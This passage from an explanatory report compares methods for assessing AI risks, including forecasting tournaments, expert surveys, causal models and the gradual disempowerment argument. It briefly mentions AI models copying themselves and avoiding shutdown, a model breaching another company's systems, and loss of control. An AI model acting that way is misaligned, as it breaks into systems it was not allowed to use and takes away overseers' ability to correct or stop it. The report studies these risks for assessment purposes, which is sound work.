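Analysts can use the matrix to check whether the experts' answers are consistent. The chance of a race times the chance of an attack given a race (0.5 × 0.20) has to equal the chance of an attack times the chance of a race given an attack (0.125 × 0.80). Both come to 10 percent here, but real experts' answers often won't match exactly.

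Koessler and Schuett suggest that AI companies could use the technique to understand how competition might develop over one or several years. They mention a 2023 application that produced scenarios for AI's global social and technical development. But they call it very complex and recommend it only for particularly important decisions. A matrix for all 24 MIT risks would need 552 conditional estimates, one for the effect of each risk on each of the others.

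A cross-impact matrix shows that events are correlated, but not why. In the example, a biological attack makes a loss of control look more likely only because it is evidence of a race. Preventing the race would therefore reduce the chance of a loss of control, but preventing the attack would not. To represent this difference, analysts need a causal network, such as the Bayesian networks used to model cyberattacks. Jackson and colleagues credit the computer scientist Judea Pearl with formalizing these networks and developing the mathematics for predicting the effects of interventions. Some of the same researchers have proposed a network for AI-enabled cyberattacks in which a high enough risk estimate could trigger an audit or a pause in deployment.

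Causal networks also need many estimates. An event with ten possible causes, each present or absent, requires 2¹⁰, or 1,024, probabilities unless the modeler simplifies. Standard networks also can't represent feedback loops, which are common in politics. For example, international tension can speed up an AI race, and the race can increase the tension. Modelers can represent such loops by giving each condition a separate variable for each year, so that tension in 2027 affects the race in 2028, but this multiplies the number of estimates. They can also use agent-based modeling, which simulates the decisions of individual companies and governments.

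Experts at a workshop described by Jackson and colleagues expected the field to need several models. Two models may produce very different estimates of the yearly damage but still show the same safeguard reducing it most. That shared result may be enough for a minister choosing between a treaty and a biosecurity program.

### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that a loop of this kind could end in an existential catastrophe without any sudden disaster. They start from the observation that people influence institutions explicitly, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and also implicitly, because institutions can't function without their work and cooperation.

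The argument then follows what happens to the economy, the state and culture as AI systems replace people.

In the United States, workers receive about 60 percent of national income, and consumer spending accounts for about 70 percent of it. Businesses therefore need people as both employees and customers. If AI systems did most of the work, wages would largely disappear and strikes would have little effect.

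Governments need people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues compare a state funded by taxes from AI companies to one funded by oil revenue, which can ignore its citizens. Soldiers can also refuse to fire on a crowd, a check on governments that might disappear if automated forces replaced them.

An ideology has so far needed human followers, which has limited how much harm it could do to people and still survive. AI systems that produce and spread ideas could remove that limit.

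Kulveit and colleagues argue that influence between these systems can do harm as easily as good. Voters can regulate companies and the press can expose governments, but the tobacco industry used its money for decades to influence both government policy and public attitudes. A remedy in one system can also weaken another. If a government supports unemployed people with taxes on AI profits, they can afford to live, but they depend on a state that no longer needs their taxes. A company or country that insists on human decisions may also lose to a competitor that doesn't.

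This could happen even if no AI system sought power and each did exactly what its owner asked. People might end up comfortable but without influence. In the worst case, AI-run businesses would outbid them for land and energy until people could no longer meet their basic needs.

This argument is a problem for any method that scores risks one at a time. An analyst might rate unemployment, weaker elections and AI-made culture as moderate harms and miss that together they could be irreversible. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking human influence directly, using indicators such as labor's share of national income, the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems, and the complexity of new laws. They also propose watching for feedback between the economy, politics and culture. Some of the MIT panelists had a similar process in mind. One put the chance of catastrophe from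 the loss of human agency at 10 percent under business as usual and 5 percent with mitigations, and cited gradual disempowerment as a reason.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that this scenario, like Kasirzadeh's accumulative one, includes only feedback that makes matters worse. In the scenario, society moves toward catastrophe without meaningful opposition, although people have often resisted or redirected new technologies. Jedlička adds that people act on what they expect as well as on what has happened. Customers who wrongly believe a bank is about to fail can ruin it by withdrawing their money, and fear of advanced AI could likewise cause major social conflict before the technology arrives. An assessment should therefore include both the possibility that resistance prevents a catastrophe and the possibility that it does serious harm.

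Kulveit and colleagues do discuss resistance. They expect economic, political and cultural pressures to weaken it, and they warn that AI-assisted policing could stop protests before they have any effect. The disagreement is therefore mainly about how strong the feedback is. Suppose that each point of influence people lose leads to a further loss of k points. If k is below 1, then

total loss = initial loss / (1 − k).

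An initial loss of 3 points grows to 6 if k is 0.5 and to 30 if k is 0.9. If k is 1 or more, the loss continues until no influence is left. If unions, courts and voters lowered k from 1.1 to 0.9, the loss would be serious but limited instead of complete. Nobody has measured anything like k for a real society, so neither side can yet show that it is right.

### Who is vulnerable and who is responsible

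Two risks with the same severity score can harm different people, and different people may be able to prevent each one. The MIT panel therefore also rated seven types of actor on two five-point scales. *Vulnerability* combined an actor's exposure to a risk with how badly the risk would hurt it. *Responsibility* combined an actor's duty to act, its ability to act, and its part in causing the harm.

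| Actor | Median vulnerability for most risks | Median responsibility for most risks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Affected stakeholders, such as the general public | 4 to 5 | 2 to 3 |
| AI users | 4 to 5 | At most 3 |
| Developers of general-purpose AI | 3 to 4 | 4 to 5 |
| Providers of computing power and data | 2 | Comparatively low |

Governance actors also received 4 to 5 for responsibility.

These ratings help show which risks the market is unlikely to fix. Suppose a safeguard costs a developer $50 million and prevents $500 million in expected harm, of which only $20 million would fall on the developer. The developer loses money by adopting it, even though the benefit to society is ten times the cost. A law that made the developer pay for more than a tenth of the harm would give it a financial reason to adopt the safeguard. The MIT AI Risk Repository notes that other dangerous industries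 use liability, insurance and enforced standards in this way, and that comparable rules for AI are still new or missing.

Saeri and colleagues point out that a race to develop AI puts developers who take precautions at a disadvantage and gives them a reason to press governments for weaker rules. Developers and governments, the two groups with the most responsibility, could therefore fail together, so an analyst shouldn't treat company safeguards and government oversight as independent protections.

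The panel also rated how vulnerable 14 sectors of the economy were. Information, finance and national security had the highest ratings overall. Health care received a median of 4 for loss of privacy, discrimination and overreliance on AI. Accommodation and food services, agriculture and manufacturing, and the arts mostly received 2 or 3.

A low rating for a sector can hide very vulnerable groups within it. The accommodation and food category also includes religious and civic organizations. One panelist objected to its low rating and cited a 2022 cyberattack on the International Committee of the Red Cross. The attack exposed the personal data of more than 515,000 people, including missing persons and families separated by war.

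The responsibility ratings are harder to interpret because they combine three things, including causing a risk and having a duty to stop it, so a developer and a regulator might both score 5 for different reasons. One panelist compared blaming regulators for AI risks to holding judges responsible for crimes. Another argued that chatbot makers should not have to protect call center workers, just as solar cell makers are not responsible for coal miners. Saeri and colleagues think that disagreements about vulnerability are mostly factual, so better evidence could settle them, but that disagreements about responsibility are mostly about values.

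### Falling behind as a risk

Governments treat competition in AI as both a danger and a necessity. A race makes accidents more likely, but a government may also fear that a rival with more advanced AI will dominate it. According to Jedlička, the current US administration regards the country's network of AI companies, investors and government agencies as critical to keeping its lead in AI and its military dominance. China's government is also spending heavily on AI research, partly for military purposes. One MIT panelist thought the practical answer to AI-driven cyberattacks was for all sides to have the capability, so that they reached a sort of equilibrium.

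The official risk documents that Chin compared in 2025 do not seem to list this fear.

| Government | How its documents classify AI risks |
| --- | --- |
| United States | One describes the characteristics of trustworthy AI without prescribing types of risk. Another has three categories: technical design, how people perceive AI systems, and guiding policies and principles. |
| China | Risks inherent in models, data and AI systems, and risks from their use: cyberspace, real-world, cognitive and ethical |
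| European Union | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; loss of control; cyber offense; harmful manipulation |

These categories do not include the loss of a technological lead. If that concern influences decisions only through economic and military strategy, nobody has to say how much extra accident risk it justifies.

Suppose two countries can each race to develop advanced AI or slow down, and a government assigns numbers to the possible harms. A catastrophic accident would do 100 units of harm to each country, and falling behind would do 50 units of harm to the country that fell behind.

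| Choices | Chance of an accident | Chance that this country falls behind | Expected harm to this country |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both slow down | 5% | 20% | 15 |
| Only this country races | 8% | 10% | 13 |
| Only the rival races | 8% | 30% | 23 |
| Both race | 11% | 20% | 21 |

This country expects less harm if it races, whatever the rival does. The rival reasons the same way, so both race and each expects 21 units of harm, when each could have expected 15 if neither raced. Neither has misjudged the danger of an accident. They need an agreement that lets each check the other's compliance, and a more accurate severity score would not provide one.

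The 50 units assigned to falling behind depend on a country's values. Racing reduces the chance of falling behind by 10 percentage points and raises the chance of an accident by 3, so it makes sense for a country only if falling behind would be more than 30 percent as bad as an accident. A government that expects to lose only some exports might put the figure at 10 units and slow down, while one that fears conquest might put it at 100 and race, even if both accept every probability in the table.

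A national assessment should also include the downsides of slowing down alone. Kulveit and colleagues warn that if some countries give up the economic benefits of AI to protect human influence, the most powerful economies may be in the countries whose people have the least influence. Competition between companies may be easier to reduce than competition between countries. One MIT panelist suggested that developers could form a jointly owned insurance company, use it to police each other, and set minimum safety standards. The panelist was less certain about what would work between countries.

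Governments may also disagree about which outcomes are harmful. On the MIT scale, authoritarian rule counts as a severe harm, which a one-party state would be unlikely to accept. Of the 211 panelists who gave a region, 167 were in North America or Europe, 17 in Asia and 2 in Africa, so a panel with a different membership might have weighed political freedom, public order and economic growth differently. In the earlier example with invented scores, swapping the weights on deaths and political order reversed the ranking of a biological attack and a concentration of power.

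If a common international assessment counted every country's position equally, one country's lead would cancel out another's loss, and the total would not reflect the risk of falling behind. But a democracy may fear that a rival's lead would spread authoritarian rule, while the rival's government may fear that the democracy's lead would threaten its survival. Both would score falling behind as very serious, so an average of their scores would hide their disagreement about whose lead is dangerous.

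## How reliable the ratings and estimates are

Every method of comparing AI risks relies at some point on people to choose a severity level, apply a criterion or estimate a probability. Their judgments are reliable if different raters agree, if the same rater answers consistently when the wording changes, and if forecasts match what later happens. Agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy, since two hundred experts might all give a disaster a 20 percent chance and be wrong.

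### The forecasting tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, recruited 169 people for its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Some were experts on particular threats, such as AI or nuclear war. The others were *superforecasters*, people with a record of accurate predictions, mostly about politics and economics over short periods. From June to October they made forecasts, discussed them in teams and revised them. The organizers gave prizes to participants who explained their reasoning well.

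Nobody can check a forecast for 2100 in time to reward it. The organizers therefore used *reciprocal scoring* for forecasts about years after 2030. Participants also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would answer, and scored higher the closer their predictions were to those answers. This rewards careful thought about what informed people believe, but those people may be wrong.

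Rose Hadshar's summary, co-written with the institute, gives the median forecasts for AI. A catastrophe here means that more than 10 percent of humanity, or about 800 million people, dies within five years, and extinction means that fewer than 5,000 people are left.

| Outcome caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
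| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |

The often-quoted 3 percent chance of extinction from AI this century is the AI experts' figure. Using the superforecasters' 0.38 percent instead would reduce the expected deaths from 246 million to 31 million. The choice of group can also change how risks rank. The superforecasters put the chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 at 4 percent, which is higher than their own estimate for an AI catastrophe but well below the AI experts' estimate of 12 percent for an AI catastrophe.

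Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion, despite incentives to share their best arguments. They suggest that participants looked for evidence that confirmed what they already believed because their forecasts about the distant future would not soon be proved wrong. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long term but not the short term, and they overestimated how worried others were.

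The superforecasters may have had blind spots too. They did better at reciprocal scoring mainly because they were better at predicting each other, and many already knew one another's views. The experts weren't a neutral sample either. About 42 percent had attended meetups of effective altruism, a movement that has long promoted work on existential risk, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters.

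The disagreement had less effect on how people wanted to divide resources. When the organizers asked how to divide an extra $10,000 or the time of 100 new researchers among the threats, both groups gave AI the largest share. Superforecasters put nuclear risk first only in a survey after the tournament, when they divided $50 billion in an imagined world with no existing efforts. A funder who is adding to existing programs may therefore not need to know which group is right.

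### An attempt to find the source of the disagreement

Josh Rosenberg and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute followed the tournament with an *adversarial collaboration*, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. They ran it in April and May 2023 and published a journal article about it in 2025. The participants were 11 "skeptics", nine of them superforecasters, and 11 "concerned" experts. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and others in effective altruism had recommended the concerned experts.

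Before the debate, the median skeptic put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 0.10 percent, and the median concerned participant put it at 25 percent. After eight weeks, the figures were 0.12 and 20 percent. Little of even that small change was due to the debate. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun to take AI risk more seriously after the release of GPT-4.

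Each group could summarize the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap. The median skeptic also spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

The groups then looked for *cruxes*, events by 2030 that would change their minds, but nothing they expected to learn by then would resolve most of their disagreement. One of the best cruxes was whether METR, an organization that tests AI models, or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would on average narrow the gap between a typical pair of participants from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

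Much of the disagreement between the skeptics and the concerned group was about timing. The skeptics gave a median probability of 90 percent that AI would outperform people in more than 95 percent of economically relevant fields by 2100, and the concerned group gave 88 percent. But the concerned group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the skeptics expected this by 2450. Over the next thousand years, the skeptics gave a 30 percent chance of a very bad outcome from AI and the concerned group gave 40 percent. These answers were closer partly because the question also covered large falls in population and very low well-being.

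The groups also started from different comparisons. The skeptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned participants thought of the large mammals that died out on most continents after humans arrived. Both comparisons draw on real history, and no forecasting record shows which fits AI better.

### How the short-term forecasts turned out

By 2025 the organizers knew the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that both groups had underestimated AI. The table shows the probability each group had given to what happened.

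| AI result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did in both fields, which made them less wrong about AI but more wrong about climate technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024 and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50.

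Across the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters did no better than a formula that assumed nothing would change. Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy considerably, which is a good reason to consult a panel instead of one expert. But forecasters' accuracy had almost no correlation with their views on long-term risk, so choosing the best short-term forecasters would not settle whether 0.38 or 3 percent is closer to the truth.

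The faster progress suggests that the superforecasters' 2022 estimates were too low by their own reasoning. In a survey after the tournament, they raised their median chance of extinction by 2100 from 0.225 percent to 1 percent, assuming that AI able to replace human labor cheaply would arrive by 2070. The experts raised theirs from 2 to 6 percent. Even if both groups were now certain that such AI would arrive by 2070, their estimates would still differ by a factor of six.

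### The tournament and the MIT ratings

The MIT panel's estimates are much higher than either tournament group's. For 18 of its 24 risks, the panel put the chance of catastrophe by 2030 between 10 and about 20 percent, roughly 30 to 2,000 times the tournament's 0.01 to 0.35 percent for AI as a whole. Saeri and colleagues reply that their definition of catastrophe was more lenient, since it required only a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, while the tournament's required 800 million deaths.

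The tournament's own figures give a rough idea of how much the number of deaths could explain. Extinction would kill about ten times as many people as the smallest disaster that counts as a catastrophe. The AI experts' forecasts for 2100 fall from 12 to 3 percent between the two, or by a factor of 4. The superforecasters' fall by a factor of 5.6. If each tenfold drop in deaths, all the way down to a million, raises the probability by the same factor r, then

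chance of 1 million deaths = chance of 800 million deaths × r^2.9,

because 800 is about 10 to the power of 2.9.

| Group | r | Forecast for 800 million deaths by 2030 | Implied chance of 1 million deaths by 2030 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI experts | 4 | 0.35% | About 20% |
| Superforecasters | 5.6 | 0.01% | About 1.5% |

On this assumption, the definition could explain the whole gap between the MIT panel and the tournament's AI experts, but the superforecasters' estimates would still be less than a tenth of the panel's highest ratings. The assumption is weak, because calculating r from the groups' 2030 forecasts instead gives probabilities above 100 percent, so the pattern can't hold at every size and date.

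The financial threshold makes the comparison even harder. Cybercrime alone may cost about $500 billion a year, so AI would do $100 billion in damage over five years if it caused only 4 percent of that crime. A panelist who added up losses this way should have given a probability far above 20 percent, while one who pictured a single disaster with mass deaths might have given a far lower one. The published averages don't show how many panelists took each approach.

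The method of combining answers also matters, because the tournament reported medians and the MIT team reported means. Three people from Samotsvety (2024), a group of experienced forecasters, put the probability of unintentional biological or chemical harm, as a possible precursor of existential risk, at 10, 2 and 0.8 percent. The median is 2 percent and the ordinary mean is 4.3 percent. Samotsvety uses the geometric mean, which gives extreme high answers less influence, and reports 2.6 percent. If 75 of 100 experts said 1 percent and 25 said 80 percent, the median would be 1 percent and the mean about 21 percent.

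The MIT panel also answered later, in late 2025, whereas the tournament's participants stopped updating their forecasts on October 31, 2022, a month before the release of ChatGPT. Some of the gap between their estimates may be a reasonable response to three years of fast progress in AI.

Saeri and colleagues also compared their results with a question on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, about whether AI would cause 1,000 deaths or $200 billion in losses. They found broad agreement "within an order of magnitude". This is a loose test, because an estimate of 20 percent would agree with any figure from 2 percent upward. The two questions also set different thresholds for deaths and financial losses.

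The best way to separate these explanations is to ask the same people about disasters of several sizes. The Forecasting Research Institute has a suitable group in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), which surveys experts, superforecasters and the public every month. According to the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the panel's ninth wave asked separately about an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10 percent of humanity, a smaller AI disaster, democratic backsliding and losses from cybercrime. Repeating such questions would also show whether people revise their estimates consistently as events unfold.

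### Who answered the MIT survey

Experts who worry about AI are probably more willing to spend hours on a survey about its dangers. An extreme case puts a limit on part of this bias. If all 663 invited or nominated experts who didn't respond had put the chance of a catastrophe from weapons and cyberattacks at zero, and the 163 who did respond had given the panel's average of 21 percent, the average for the whole group would be about 4 percent. Self-selection could easily have doubled the estimates, but it can't alone explain a gap of several hundredfold.

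Having specialists rate only their own field can distort the ranking if some fields exaggerate their danger more than others. People may study misalignment because they fear it, and study the transparency of AI systems for other reasons, which would push misalignment up the list. Saeri and colleagues accept that their experts may be more concerned than most, and that superforecasters might be better calibrated, meaning that their stated probabilities would more closely match how often things happen. They chose specialists because they thought generalists lacked the knowledge to tell 24 technical risks apart.

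The panel's geography probably has less effect on the size of the estimates. About 79 percent of the panelists who gave a region were from Europe or North America. If they put a risk at 20 percent and everyone else put it at 10 percent, the average would be about 18 percent. Giving the two groups equal weight would lower it to 15 percent. A shift of that size could change the order of closely ranked risks, but it wouldn't make a serious danger negligible. Saeri and colleagues suggest reweighting the sample in future studies.

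The averages for some risks are less reliable because fewer people rated them. For environmental harm, 34 people gave an average of 12 percent for the scenario with mitigations. If one of them had answered 80 percent, removing that person would have lowered the average to just below 10 percent. Among the 120 people with expertise in dangerous capabilities, the same answer would have moved the average by less than one percentage point.

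The panelists agreed on vulnerability and responsibility mostly in extreme cases. They reached consensus on 81 percent of the vulnerability ratings with a median of 5, the highest score, but on only 14 percent of those with a median of 3. This gap partly reflects how consensus was defined. At least 90 percent of raters had to be within one point of the median, and more than 60 percent (more than 50 percent according to the supplement) had to choose the median itself. At least half the raters must have chosen 5 for the median to be 5, because no higher score exists, while the median can be 3 even if far fewer than half chose 3. The panel did agree that the public is highly vulnerable, but the difference in agreement between high and middle scores is smaller than these percentages suggest.

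The researchers set no consensus threshold for severity. They propose adversarial collaboration to address the panelists' disagreement about the chance of catastrophe. Rosenberg and colleagues' experience suggests that this would do more to explain the disagreement than to reduce it.

### How wording changes the answer

The tournament's organizers also surveyed 912 college graduates. When asked for a percentage, the typical respondent gave a 2 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. In a follow-up, the organizers listed some familiar probabilities, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of dying from lightning, and asked people from the same sample to answer in the form "1 in X". The median answer was 1 in 30 million, about 600,000 times lower.

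It isn't clear that either answer reflects what people believe. People rarely see percentages below 1, so they may say "2 percent" when they just mean "very unlikely". The examples in the follow-up included some tiny probabilities, which may have lowered the answers. The comparison covered only the public, and experts who have thought about the question for years are probably harder to sway. But even if the effect on experts were a thousand times smaller, it would still change their estimates by a factor of 600.

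AI researchers also give inconsistent answers as a group. In a 2022 survey by the research project AI Impacts, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment was 5 percent. The median was 10 percent when the question asked only about people failing to control AI. The second outcome is part of the first, so it can't be more likely. Different researchers answered the two questions, and many answers were close to the boundary between 5 and 10 percent, so chance may explain the reversal. Even so, it shows that a difference of that size between medians is weak evidence of a real difference in risk.

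Wording can also affect who answers. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, was one of about 20,000 researchers AI Impacts invited to take part in a later survey. He declined after reading the questions because he thought many of them took the existential-risk perspective for granted. If others with his views also declined, the wording raised the estimates by keeping them out of the sample.

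The MIT form may have had a similar effect on small probabilities. A panelist who divided the 100 points in whole numbers couldn't enter anything between 0 and 1 percent. An undecided panelist might also have spread the points evenly, which would put 20 percent on catastrophe. Even splits alone can't explain the results, because they give a mean severity of 3 and the top risks scored about 3.5. To measure the form's effect, researchers could give half of a new panel the original form and the other half a version with the top level split in two, one for disasters that kill between 1 million and 100 million people and one for anything worse. If the combined estimate for the two new levels were much higher than the estimate for the original single level, the form would be influencing the estimates.

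### Agreement about real incidents

Raters should find it easier to agree about past incidents because they don't have to predict anything. Mylius's spot checks compared a language model's severity ratings with one person's. They didn't measure agreement between people, which would require at least two people to rate the same incidents independently.

A high rate of agreement can also mislead, because most incidents are minor. Suppose that two people each rate 100 incidents and each call 90 minor and 10 serious. If they assigned the labels at random, they would still agree 82 percent of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). Statisticians correct for this with *Cohen's kappa*:

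kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Suppose two people each rate 10 of 100 incidents as serious. By chance alone, they would be expected to agree on 82 of the 100. If they agree on 90, kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / 0.18, or about 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. They both call the same 5 incidents serious and disagree about 10 others. A scale for comparing catastrophes has to work at its upper end, so researchers should report agreement on the serious cases separately.

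### What incidents can test

Incident counts are a good test of forecasts about frequent harms, such as fraud with faked voices. But the counts can mislead, because they also depend on what share of cases people notice. If journalists notice a tenth of all cases one year and a fifth the next, the number of reports doubles even if the number of cases stays the same.

For disasters without precedent, the absence of incidents is weak evidence about how likely they are. No AI disaster killed a million people in the four years after ChatGPT's release, but even if the yearly chance were 50 percent, four years without one would happen about 6 percent of the time. Ruling out a 1 percent yearly chance with similar confidence would take about 300 years without such a disaster, and AI would have to stay the same throughout.

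If no catastrophe happens by 2030, that will do little to settle the disagreement between the MIT panel and the superforecasters. Suppose a reader considers two forecasters equally credible, one who gives a 20 percent chance of catastrophe by then and one who gives 0.01 percent. If nothing happens, the reader's confidence in the second forecaster should rise only from 50 to about 56 percent. A catastrophe would be decisive, but it would come too late for the forecast to help people prevent it.

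Smaller incidents can still test individual steps toward a disaster. The Hugging Face breach showed that a model can get into another company's systems. An analyst who had considered that step nearly impossible should raise the estimate for every pathway that includes it. The breach didn't show whether people would fail to stop a more capable system, or how many would die if they failed. Those later steps largely determine whether an incident becomes a catastrophe, and analysts still rely on judgment to estimate them.
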